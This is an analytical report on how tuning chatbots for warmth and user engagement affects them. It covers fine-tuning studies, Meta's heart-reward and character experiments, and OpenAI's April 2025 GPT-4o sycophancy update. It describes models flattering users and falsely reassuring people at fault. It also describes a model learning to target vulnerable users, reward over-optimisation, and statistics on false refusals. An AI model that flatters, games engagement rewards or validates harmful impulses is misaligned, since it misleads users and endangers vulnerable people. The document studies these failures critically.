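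Shi and colleagues pose a more serious challenge. They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using either warm rewrites or the original replies. Training on the original replies often harmed performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. A DeepSeek model's trivia score fell from 49% to 44% with the warm replies and to 35% with the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and tests that ask for short factual answers.

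Differences between the two studies could explain why this seems to contradict the cold control. The cold control left out the Oxford study's smallest models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on about ten times as many conversations. GPT-4o had also rewritten the cold replies, whereas the plain replies in the later study were left as ChatGPT wrote them. Rewriting by a stronger model may have improved the data enough to offset some of the damage. Much of the loss of accuracy in small models may therefore come from fine-tuning on unsuitable data, but the cold control is still good evidence against that explanation for larger models.

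Shi and colleagues provide less evidence about sycophancy. They tested whether a model would pick the opinion that matched the user's, and the original models already did so at least 93% of the time, which left little room to get worse. Their tests with emotional users produced one result that conflicts with the Oxford study. Adding an emotional sentence to medical reasoning questions lowered the original Llama's score by 14 points, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. The score of a warm version trained on better-matched data fell by only 4 points.

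Another possible cause is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more broadly. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code also behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to erosion of the internal structures that support a model's good behaviour. Warmth training might cause similar erosion, and factual errors would be one of many effects.

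General erosion doesn't fit the evidence well. It should have weakened refusal, but tests on AdvBench showed no such change. It also wouldn't explain why the extra errors depended so much on whether the user was sad or deferential. However, AdvBench measures only refusal, so it would miss other symptoms, such as unprompted disturbing opinions.

Training a model to sound warm could plausibly also make it more evasive. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warmth and evasion may occur together in the human writing that models learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation but haven't tested it. A warm tone isn't needed to explain every rise in agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became more sycophantic after training on apparently neutral comparisons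 between replies.

### Other personality traits

Warmth is close to agreeableness, one of the five broad personality traits in psychology. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and used system prompts to have 13 small models play each of them. The models first filled in a questionnaire about each character's agreeableness, then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a question like "Don't you agree?"

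In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. But in the same nine models, the average character agreed less often than the plain assistant did. Llama agreed with 36% of opinions as the plain assistant and with 5% on average when playing a character. Giving a chatbot a personality therefore doesn't have to make it more sycophantic, and a company should compare a new persona with the product it replaces as well as with other personas.

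The link did not hold for every model. The largest, GPT-OSS 20B, showed a moderate correlation in the opposite direction. The test also counted any agreement as sycophancy, including agreement with reasonable opinions.

How a company produces a trait also affects how well the model performs. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues used different methods to give two small models each of the five traits. Fine-tuning produced the traits most strongly but made the models worse at other tasks. Examples in the prompt worked nearly as well and reduced performance only slightly. The Oxford study likewise found that a warm system prompt did less damage than warm training.

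### Attempts to get warmth without the loss

Several researchers have changed the training data to try to keep the warmth and avoid the harm. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples from subjects like those in their tests, such as mathematics, medicine and emotional support. When they trained models on warm replies to these questions, most of the earlier accuracy losses shrank or disappeared.

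Honesty under pressure didn't recover in the same way. One of their tests checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when the user pushes it to, for example by demanding an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%.

The researchers also trained versions to be direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm with people who wanted emotional support. These versions scored higher for honesty than the uniformly warm ones (42%, 51% and 62%) but were less empathetic by most measures. Only the Qwen version scored higher for honesty than its original model. Some of the improvement in honesty may come from practice at correcting mistaken users rather than from tone. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

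Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, then write warm and calming answers to them. They trained four models on these exchanges, aiming to teach them to stay friendly without giving in. All four became warmer than the originals, and their rate of failing to refuse was lower than that of the ordinary warm versions in seven of eight comparisons, though only three of those differences remain significant after correction for multiple tests. They also instructed GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when necessary in its answers, so the sceptical messages may not explain all of the improvement.

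*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best separates empathy from the pursuit of approval. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on conversations with simulated users, with each user's emotional state at the end as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of such users from none to half and kept the rest of the training the same.

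The researchers tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. After training without validation-seeking users, the figure was still 34% to 36%. It rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of those users.

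The models hadn't lost the ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues measured that ability with a standard formula:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of blameless authors whom the model reassures, F is the share of at-fault authors whom it reassures, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The original model reassured 61% of the blameless and 34% of those at fault, which gives a d′ of about 0.69. A model that reassured 75% and 50% would have almost the same d′, but it would wrongly reassure many more of those at fault. The trained models changed in roughly this way. They distinguished the two groups about as well as before but reassured more people in both.

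Williams and colleagues' chatbot could see notes about each user and learned to target vulnerable users. This model couldn't see what each user wanted, so it became more lenient with everyone. Wrongful reassurance rose by 11 points even for people who asked it to be honest and tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points for people who made no such request. When the researchers stated each user's wish during training, the model instead targeted users who wanted validation and reassured nearly all of them, whether or not they were at fault.

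These results suggest that empathy training itself matters less than which users' reactions supply the reward. A company that trains on real users' reactions can't ensure that none of them want validation, and may not know what share do. The experiment doesn't show that a noticeably warmer model would have stayed as honest, because the trained models scored about the same as the original or lower on a separate measure of emotional warmth.

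## Live tests at Meta of chatbots tuned for engagement

Simulated users reward whatever researchers tell them to reward, so they can't show how much harm engagement tuning does in a real product. Engineers at Meta have published the two most detailed accounts of tuning chatbots on real users. In one project, they trained Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to earn more heart reactions. In the other, they spent more than a year making the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. Both projects reported good evidence that engagement rose. Both teams also concluded that safety had not suffered, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

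### Earlier experiments with real conversations

By 2023, Irvine and colleagues had shown on the companion app Chai that choosing replies with a reward model trained on user signals could make conversations much longer. Reward models trained on users' star ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%, while one trained to predict whether the user would continue lengthened them by 51%. A company that wanted longer conversations therefore had reason to train on users' behavior rather than their ratings. The most effective model for retention predicted whether the user would keep talking and not ask for a different reply. It raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 30%.

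The Chai tests did not measure harm, but a study that year from Meta and New York University, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, did. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies that people had received from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, to train classifiers that predicted how a user would react to a reply. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, and a classifier picked the one with the highest score.

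| How the reply was chosen | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 17% | 9% |
| Most probable of the 20, according to BlenderBot itself | 16% | 7% |
| Most likely to get any answer | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Most likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words | 8.5% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that provocative replies goad people into answering again. People who compared the replies preferred those chosen to get a joyful answer over the original BlenderBot's, but did not prefer those chosen simply to get an answer. This resembles the pattern on X, where replies often came from arguments and likes did not. Every percentage is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 replies per method, and with so few the rise from 17% to 24.5% could just about be chance. No one chatted with the modified versions, so the study shows which replies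 are selected using each signal but not how those replies affect users.

### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI can press on a reply to leave a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as their training signal partly because the meaning is clear and partly because hearts correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, since people who already like the product may give more hearts.

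The researchers trained a user-signal reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. The model scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely reduced this bias. The researchers left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to correct for the bias.

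The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score. The score weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

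| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies and is too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send dozens.

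Han and colleagues report a loss of helpfulness of 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Under the standard formula for reward models, a gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. This loss is noticeable but smaller than "16%" may suggest.

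The most visible change was that the tuned versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their replies were about the same length as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The tuned versions also began to say goodbye often. People often leave a heart on the last message of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and training then produced phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it answered that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish and the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

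This is an unusually visible case of over-optimization. It also shows that a chatbot can behave differently depending on which measure of engagement it is trained on. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so training on hearts apparently made the assistant do less to keep people talking. A company that trained on session length instead would have no reason to teach its chatbot to say goodbye, and might well teach it to discourage users from leaving.

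### What happened to Meta AI's safety

Han and colleagues' results show that helpfulness and safety both got worse in the two tuned versions. Violations rose by about an eighth, from 11.4% to nearly 13%. The introduction says that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the paper later acknowledges the declines.

The researchers don't say how many prompts they tested, so it's unclear whether that rise is real. With 1,000 prompts, the baseline would have had 114 violations and the moderate version 128, a gap that could easily be chance. The same difference in rates would need about 4,000 prompts per version to be statistically significant, or perhaps fewer if the researchers compared the versions prompt by prompt.

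The change is in the direction one would expect from the reward model's bias against refusals. The moderate version produced more violations and refused fewer harmless requests, as if it had become slightly less willing to refuse anything. Under Shapira and colleagues' theory, training should have little effect on a model that almost never gives harmful replies, but this model already gave them in more than a tenth of the tests, so training could amplify them.

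However, tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations any further. Helpfulness fell roughly in proportion to the weight, while goodbyes rose quickly at first and then more slowly. With only three weights tested, it is unclear which of these patterns would continue. The result supports the claim that a developer can predict the direction of some changes, but not the stronger claim that safety gets steadily worse as pressure increases.

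Another, less worrying possible explanation for the declines is that adding a third goal left less of the training weight for the other two. Safety had 30% of the weight in the baseline, 27% in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues offer this as a reason for the trade-off, though they also found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated. They could have separated the two explanations by training another version that gave the same weight to a goal unrelated to hearts, such as tidy formatting. If violations rose just as much in that version, the cause would be the lower weight on safety, and more safety training might be enough to fix the problem.

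The safety tests also provide little evidence of whether the assistant treated users with care. Meta trained the safety reward model on adversarial prompts and replies with harmful intent, then applied it to a separate set of adversarial prompts while training the assistant. The safety reward therefore didn't directly limit what the assistant learned from the heart reward in ordinary conversations. A cheerful assistant could flatter or falsely reassure someone in those conversations, and hearts rose most in the most personal ones. The researchers report no measure of flattery, false reassurance or dependence.

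The examples they give are mixed. One high-scoring reply urges someone attached to the "thug life" to choose a path of redemption, which is not indulgent. In another example, a user says they are having a bad day, and both replies offer to talk about what is bothering them. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring one ends by saying that tough times are temporary and listing some resources. The list might help a person in crisis, but someone who wanted to talk might have found the question more inviting.

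### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

The project on AI characters lasted longer, and its main goal was engagement. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight after.

After each release, Meta collected new conversations from the public and its own testers. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and engineers used these rankings to update their reward models. To build the next version, the engineers had a family of models write several replies to real users' messages, and trained the new version to imitate the highest-scoring ones. They then fixed urgent safety or style problems with a small round of training on pairs of replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the model towards replies that scored highly on the reward model trained on the annotators' rankings.

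The engineers used the predictions of continued chat and thumbs-up only in the first of these stages. They kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning because they expected the model to exploit them. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question before it, so a reward model trained on thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. It also closely resembles how training on hearts taught Meta AI to say goodbye.

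Using annotators as the main source of reward is a partial safeguard if Shapira and colleagues are right that people are more likely to reward flattery when it is aimed at them. However, some annotators rated replies to their own messages, and none judged whether a reply was good for the user. The prediction of whether users will keep chatting also resembles the signal that favoured controversial replies in the BlenderBot study, and Meta's engineers don't report checking whether it had the same effect.

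Meta tested each version for a week, usually giving 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. The table shows the change in engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them if they used them at all). The last column shows how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to messages from the public over the previous version's.

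| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% |

Six of the eight versions increased both breadth and depth, according to Nie and colleagues' own figures, though they write that seven did. Breadth fell slightly in version 8, and depth fell in version 12. In four versions, both increases were statistically significant. The overall trend is still convincing. If the gains lasted and compounded, breadth would have grown by about 21% over the eight versions and depth by about 74%, but week-long tests can't show whether the gains lasted.

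Some of the growth came from changes other than persona tuning. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, and this feature alone increased breadth by 1.7%, almost exactly that version's total gain. In version 10, the characters began to send pictures without being asked, and the engineers credit this with most of the improvement. The large gains in versions 11, 13 and 14 are harder to attribute because Meta was changing its data and training methods at the same time.

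### Why version 12 failed

Engagement depth fell when real users tried version 12, although the version had looked like an improvement before release. The reward model scored its replies higher 71% of the time on messages from the public, the highest share of any version, but only 44% of the time on messages from Meta's own testers.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. It had learned the preferences in one set of conversations too closely, and they didn't carry over to real use. They also blame excessive emojis, but their figures for each version don't support this. Emojis appeared in 17% of version 12's replies in tests, compared with 28% of version 1's. Afterwards they treated a wide gap between the two scores as a warning and set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's preference, although version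 14 exceeded it and had the largest gain in breadth.

This failure is good evidence that over-optimization happens in real products. The A/B test detected it within a week only because engagement fell. If version 12 had kept people talking by flattering them, it would have passed the same test.

### Whether the characters became safer

Nie and colleagues conclude that developers can optimize for engagement, steerability and safety together. Steerability is how well a character keeps to the personality and instructions its creator wrote. Nie and colleagues report several measures of the characters' behaviour, most of which improved.

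| Measure | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals, testers' messages | 19.6% (version 1) | 14.6% (version 15) |
| False refusals, public's messages | 48.8% (version 9) | 20.4% (version 15) |
| Preachy tone | 26.9% (version 3) | 18.6% (version 6) |
| Positive sentiment | 47.3% (version 1) | 63.0% (version 8) |
| Broken character instructions | 26.6% (version 2) | 5.8% (version 8) |

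The fall in false refusals on the public's messages given in the main text, from over 20% to under 5%, doesn't match the results for individual versions. The figures above for preachy tone, positive sentiment and broken instructions stop at or before version 8, the first one released after the launch, so they don't cover the largest gains in engagement. On other measures that cover later versions, the share of replies without a preachy tone reached 95% in version 11, and the share that broke instructions in a broader test fell less, from about 27% to 16%.

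The paper doesn't give a rate of unsafe outputs for any of the 15 versions. On safety, it describes only Meta's procedures. Automatic classifiers check new characters, users' messages and the model's replies, and block anything they classify as unsafe. People review uncertain cases. Meta releases a new version only after it passes automated tests and withstands testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

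The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether engagement tuning made the characters safer or less safe. Assuming that Meta followed its procedures, every released version passed its tests, but a model can become much less safe and still pass. If the limit were 5%, for example, its rate of unsafe replies could rise from 1% to 4%. Because of the filters, a model could also write more unsafe replies without users seeing more of them. Companies often keep such figures private, so their absence isn't evidence of a bad result either.

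The measures Meta did publish can't fill the gap, because a less careful model could also score better on them. A chatbot that never refused would have no false refusals, and one that never warned users about a bad plan would sound less preachy. A more positive tone could come with more factual errors, since the Oxford experiments linked warmth to such errors, especially when users were sad. A character whose creator made it jealous and possessive would follow its instructions by making the user feel guilty for leaving.

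### The case for improving both together

Meta's engineers nevertheless reasonably argue that engagement and safety needn't conflict. A character that refuses to discuss a harmless subject or lectures its user is less engaging and less useful, so correcting these faults improves both. The annotators who ranked replies for engagement also marked broken instructions and rewrote bad replies, which gave Meta training data for several goals. The engineers also point out that problems tended to be temporary. For example, false refusals on testers' messages rose to 29% in version 5 but had fallen to 22% by version 7. The heart experiment gives their argument some support, because hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated and the moderate version lost little helpfulness.

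This process corrects only the faults somebody measures. The main measures Nie and colleagues list include emojis, bullet points and walls of text, but not flattery, delusions or emotional dependence. A company that tracks needless refusals and rewards engagement will quickly notice when its model becomes too cautious, but it may not notice when the model becomes too agreeable, since its users will mostly be pleased.

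To check the claim for refusal, Meta would have to publish the rates of both unsafe replies and false refusals for every version, using the same prompts and reporting the number of prompts. If both rates fell, the model would have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If only false refusals fell, it might have become more permissive instead. The figures should cover the model's replies before filtering as well as what users saw.

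Researchers would need to test care for the user separately, particularly in role-play and conversations about relationships, and report separate results for vulnerable users. They would also need to compare each version with one trained in the same way but without the engagement reward. The heart experiment had such a baseline, but the character project didn't, because every new version differed from the last in many ways.

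Live tests would also have to allow for changes in what people ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users adjust their messages to the chatbot, so a new version can score better by attracting easier prompts without handling any given prompt better. For example, if a more playful character drew people into jokes and away from serious subjects, its rate of unsafe replies would fall even if it dealt with a suicidal user as badly as before. Testing every version on a fixed set of prompts avoids this problem but misses harm that builds up as the user and the chatbot respond to each other, so a company needs both kinds of test. A week-long test may also be too short, because people can be drawn to a new version just because it is new, or take time to discover what it does well.

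A later experiment at another company shows that measuring welfare alongside engagement is practical. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a new version of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. The reward combined the chance that a user would return, signs of progress (such as gaining an insight or committing to a healthy action) and feelings towards the chatbot (such as appreciation). For three weeks, about 6,700 people used the new version and as many used the old one. The share who returned within a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version, while total chatting time didn't differ significantly.

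The researchers also classified what users wrote. Positive emotions, insights and reports of rewarding activities became more common. Signs of distress didn't change significantly, though a small increase is possible. General distress appeared in 17.0% of exchanges with the new version and 16.4% with the old. Because these measures come from users' messages, they don't directly show whether the chatbot's replies were safe or whether anyone's depression improved.

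Before the live test, Zhu and colleagues used simulated users to test the effect of rewarding a single kind of behaviour. Rewarding only agreement with the user achieved 95% of the full reward's gain in predicted retention. The simulated users also expressed less distress and wrote shorter messages. The researchers concluded that they were disclosing less, not feeling better, although the drop in distress would look like better care on a dashboard. Rewarding longer messages drew out more distress and rumination. The researchers tested neither version on real people because of the risk to vulnerable users.

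Even the version they released increased the share of exchanges in which users agreed with the chatbot from 13.4% to 15.0%. Its advice may have improved, or it may have been telling people what they wanted to hear. The researchers acknowledge that their labels can't distinguish a better working relationship from sycophancy.

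## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's A/B tests could detect when people used a chatbot less, but not when they liked it because it flattered them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after the new version did well in a similar test. The company noticed a problem within two days.

### What OpenAI changed

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers a useful signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

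OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence that it does so in general.

The invented example of the business plan shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. The frank reply scored 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for its chance of a thumbs-up, and the flattering one scored 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy starts with all the weight and two changes each move 15% of the total weight to the thumbs-up score, the frank reply still leads by 0.74 to 0.65 after either change alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.69 to 0.68 after both. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. OpenAI hasn't published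 its weights, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

The updated model flattered users. OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such responses raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but gave no figures for how common they were.

### How the update passed review

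OpenAI's review had several stages, and the update got through them all.

| Stage | What it measured | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good, but the tests weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy |
| Spot checks | Experienced model designers' sense of how the model behaved | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
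| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects like suicide and health | Sycophancy wasn't among the faults that could block a release |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and weaknesses that attackers could exploit | OpenAI used these for potentially frontier models and risky new products, and they targeted other dangers |
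| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it partly measured what training had rewarded. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should get more of them in a test, whether or not its replies are good for users.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Under the company's Model Spec, the assistant was already supposed to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them, as Fortune pointed out at the time.

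The update's metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it, some of them more because of its tone and style than because of sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight, since a company that withheld every model a tester disliked would release very little. A sycophancy test would have let OpenAI check whether the testers were right.

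### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its fuller account of 2 May, it also cited the combination of changes and the failures of review. The two accounts differ slightly on thumbs ratings. OpenAI first described them as a normal part of shaping the model, then said that the update had introduced an additional reward based on them. It may have been using the ratings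 in some other way before April.

### What employees told reporters

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a November 2025 New York Times investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted. According to their sources, staff called the winning version of the update "HH". By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team, and HH reportedly did well on it.

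The reporters describe a more specific warning than OpenAI does. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but the reporters' account suggests the company knew more.

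The accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI says several changes together caused the problem. According to the New York Times investigation, the teams that examined HH found that the sole cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Going back to the earlier version didn't fully solve the problem. That version, "GG", dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders had also begun receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

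The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) suggests that training on users' preferences had a longer history. It reports that a shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had greatly increased the number of daily users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. According to further passages quoted in ziyunli's blog notes of the same title, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals because users liked the results, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

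### What the case can show about cause

The update as a whole almost certainly caused the sudden change that users noticed. They began complaining immediately, and OpenAI's own monitoring also showed the change. It is much harder to say which part of the update was responsible.

The update combined changes to feedback, memory and data. OpenAI could have learned a lot by comparing the full update with three versions that each left out one change. It reports no such comparison in its published accounts, and it presented its explanation as an early assessment. The system message used at launch may have been a fourth change, since Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI staff partly blamed it.

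Even that comparison might not identify a single cause. If the flattery disappeared when OpenAI left out the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the reward would have been necessary, but it might not have caused the flattery without the other changes. For example, if the flattery depended on both the reward and memory, removing either would have stopped it.

As with Meta's experiment on hearts, it is unclear whether the new reward trained the model to flatter or only reduced the influence of a signal that discouraged flattery.

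The A/B test may also have selected for flattery, regardless of what the training rewarded. OpenAI's engineers had made the candidate versions with slightly different recipes, and some may have happened to be more flattering and to bring people back more often. OpenAI could check whether HH was more sycophantic than the candidates it rejected. But people may also have returned to HH for its better memory or other improvements.

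The case therefore supports the most modest version of the claim that engagement pressure has predictable effects. Staff reportedly warned of the danger in advance, and the harm was of the kind one would expect from the theory and the experiments with simulated users. The case doesn't show that harm rises steadily with the weight on user feedback, because nobody has published results for different weights. It also doesn't show whether refusal changed, because a model can pass the safety evaluations and still refuse harmful requests less often than before.

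### What OpenAI promised and what it optimizes for

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks, let some volunteers try models before release, add sycophancy tests to its review and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

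OpenAI had promised in its first statement to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Doing so should help with harms that people eventually notice, such as bad advice that costs them money. It would do less for someone who remains happy with a false belief that ChatGPT has confirmed.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. HH reportedly did well on daily returns, so this measure can favour a model that OpenAI itself considers harmful.

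In December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. They report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from its popularity. The instruction shows that OpenAI still had a commercial reason to train on users' reactions. But by then the company had replaced GPT-4o as the default and changed how it used feedback, so it wasn't necessarily repeating the mistake it made in April.

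### Protest and the cost of a safer model

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. Some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observes that the industry had mostly judged new models by their test scores and thought little about how replacing one would affect people who relied on it for companionship.

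OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) says some had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and that one woman told the BBC she had been in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

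OpenAI's official reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Officials also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's appeal, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

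The protests don't prove that people missed being flattered. The campaign was still active in October 2026, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) quoted a supporter who praised the model's grasp of jokes and tone. Users also protested in November, when OpenAI announced that it would retire a much later model, GPT-5.6. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that its fans considered the replacement inferior. People evidently become attached to models for several reasons and dislike losing one they are used to.

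Evidence that OpenAI lost users because of its safer models is limited. According to the New York Times investigation, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but doesn't attribute this to safer models. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and Turley told staff that the company was facing its strongest competition ever. Estimating the effect of safer models on user numbers would require a controlled comparison of retention, which OpenAI hasn't published.

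### Lawsuits and the states' investigation

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The best-known suit came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025 and killed himself in April. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

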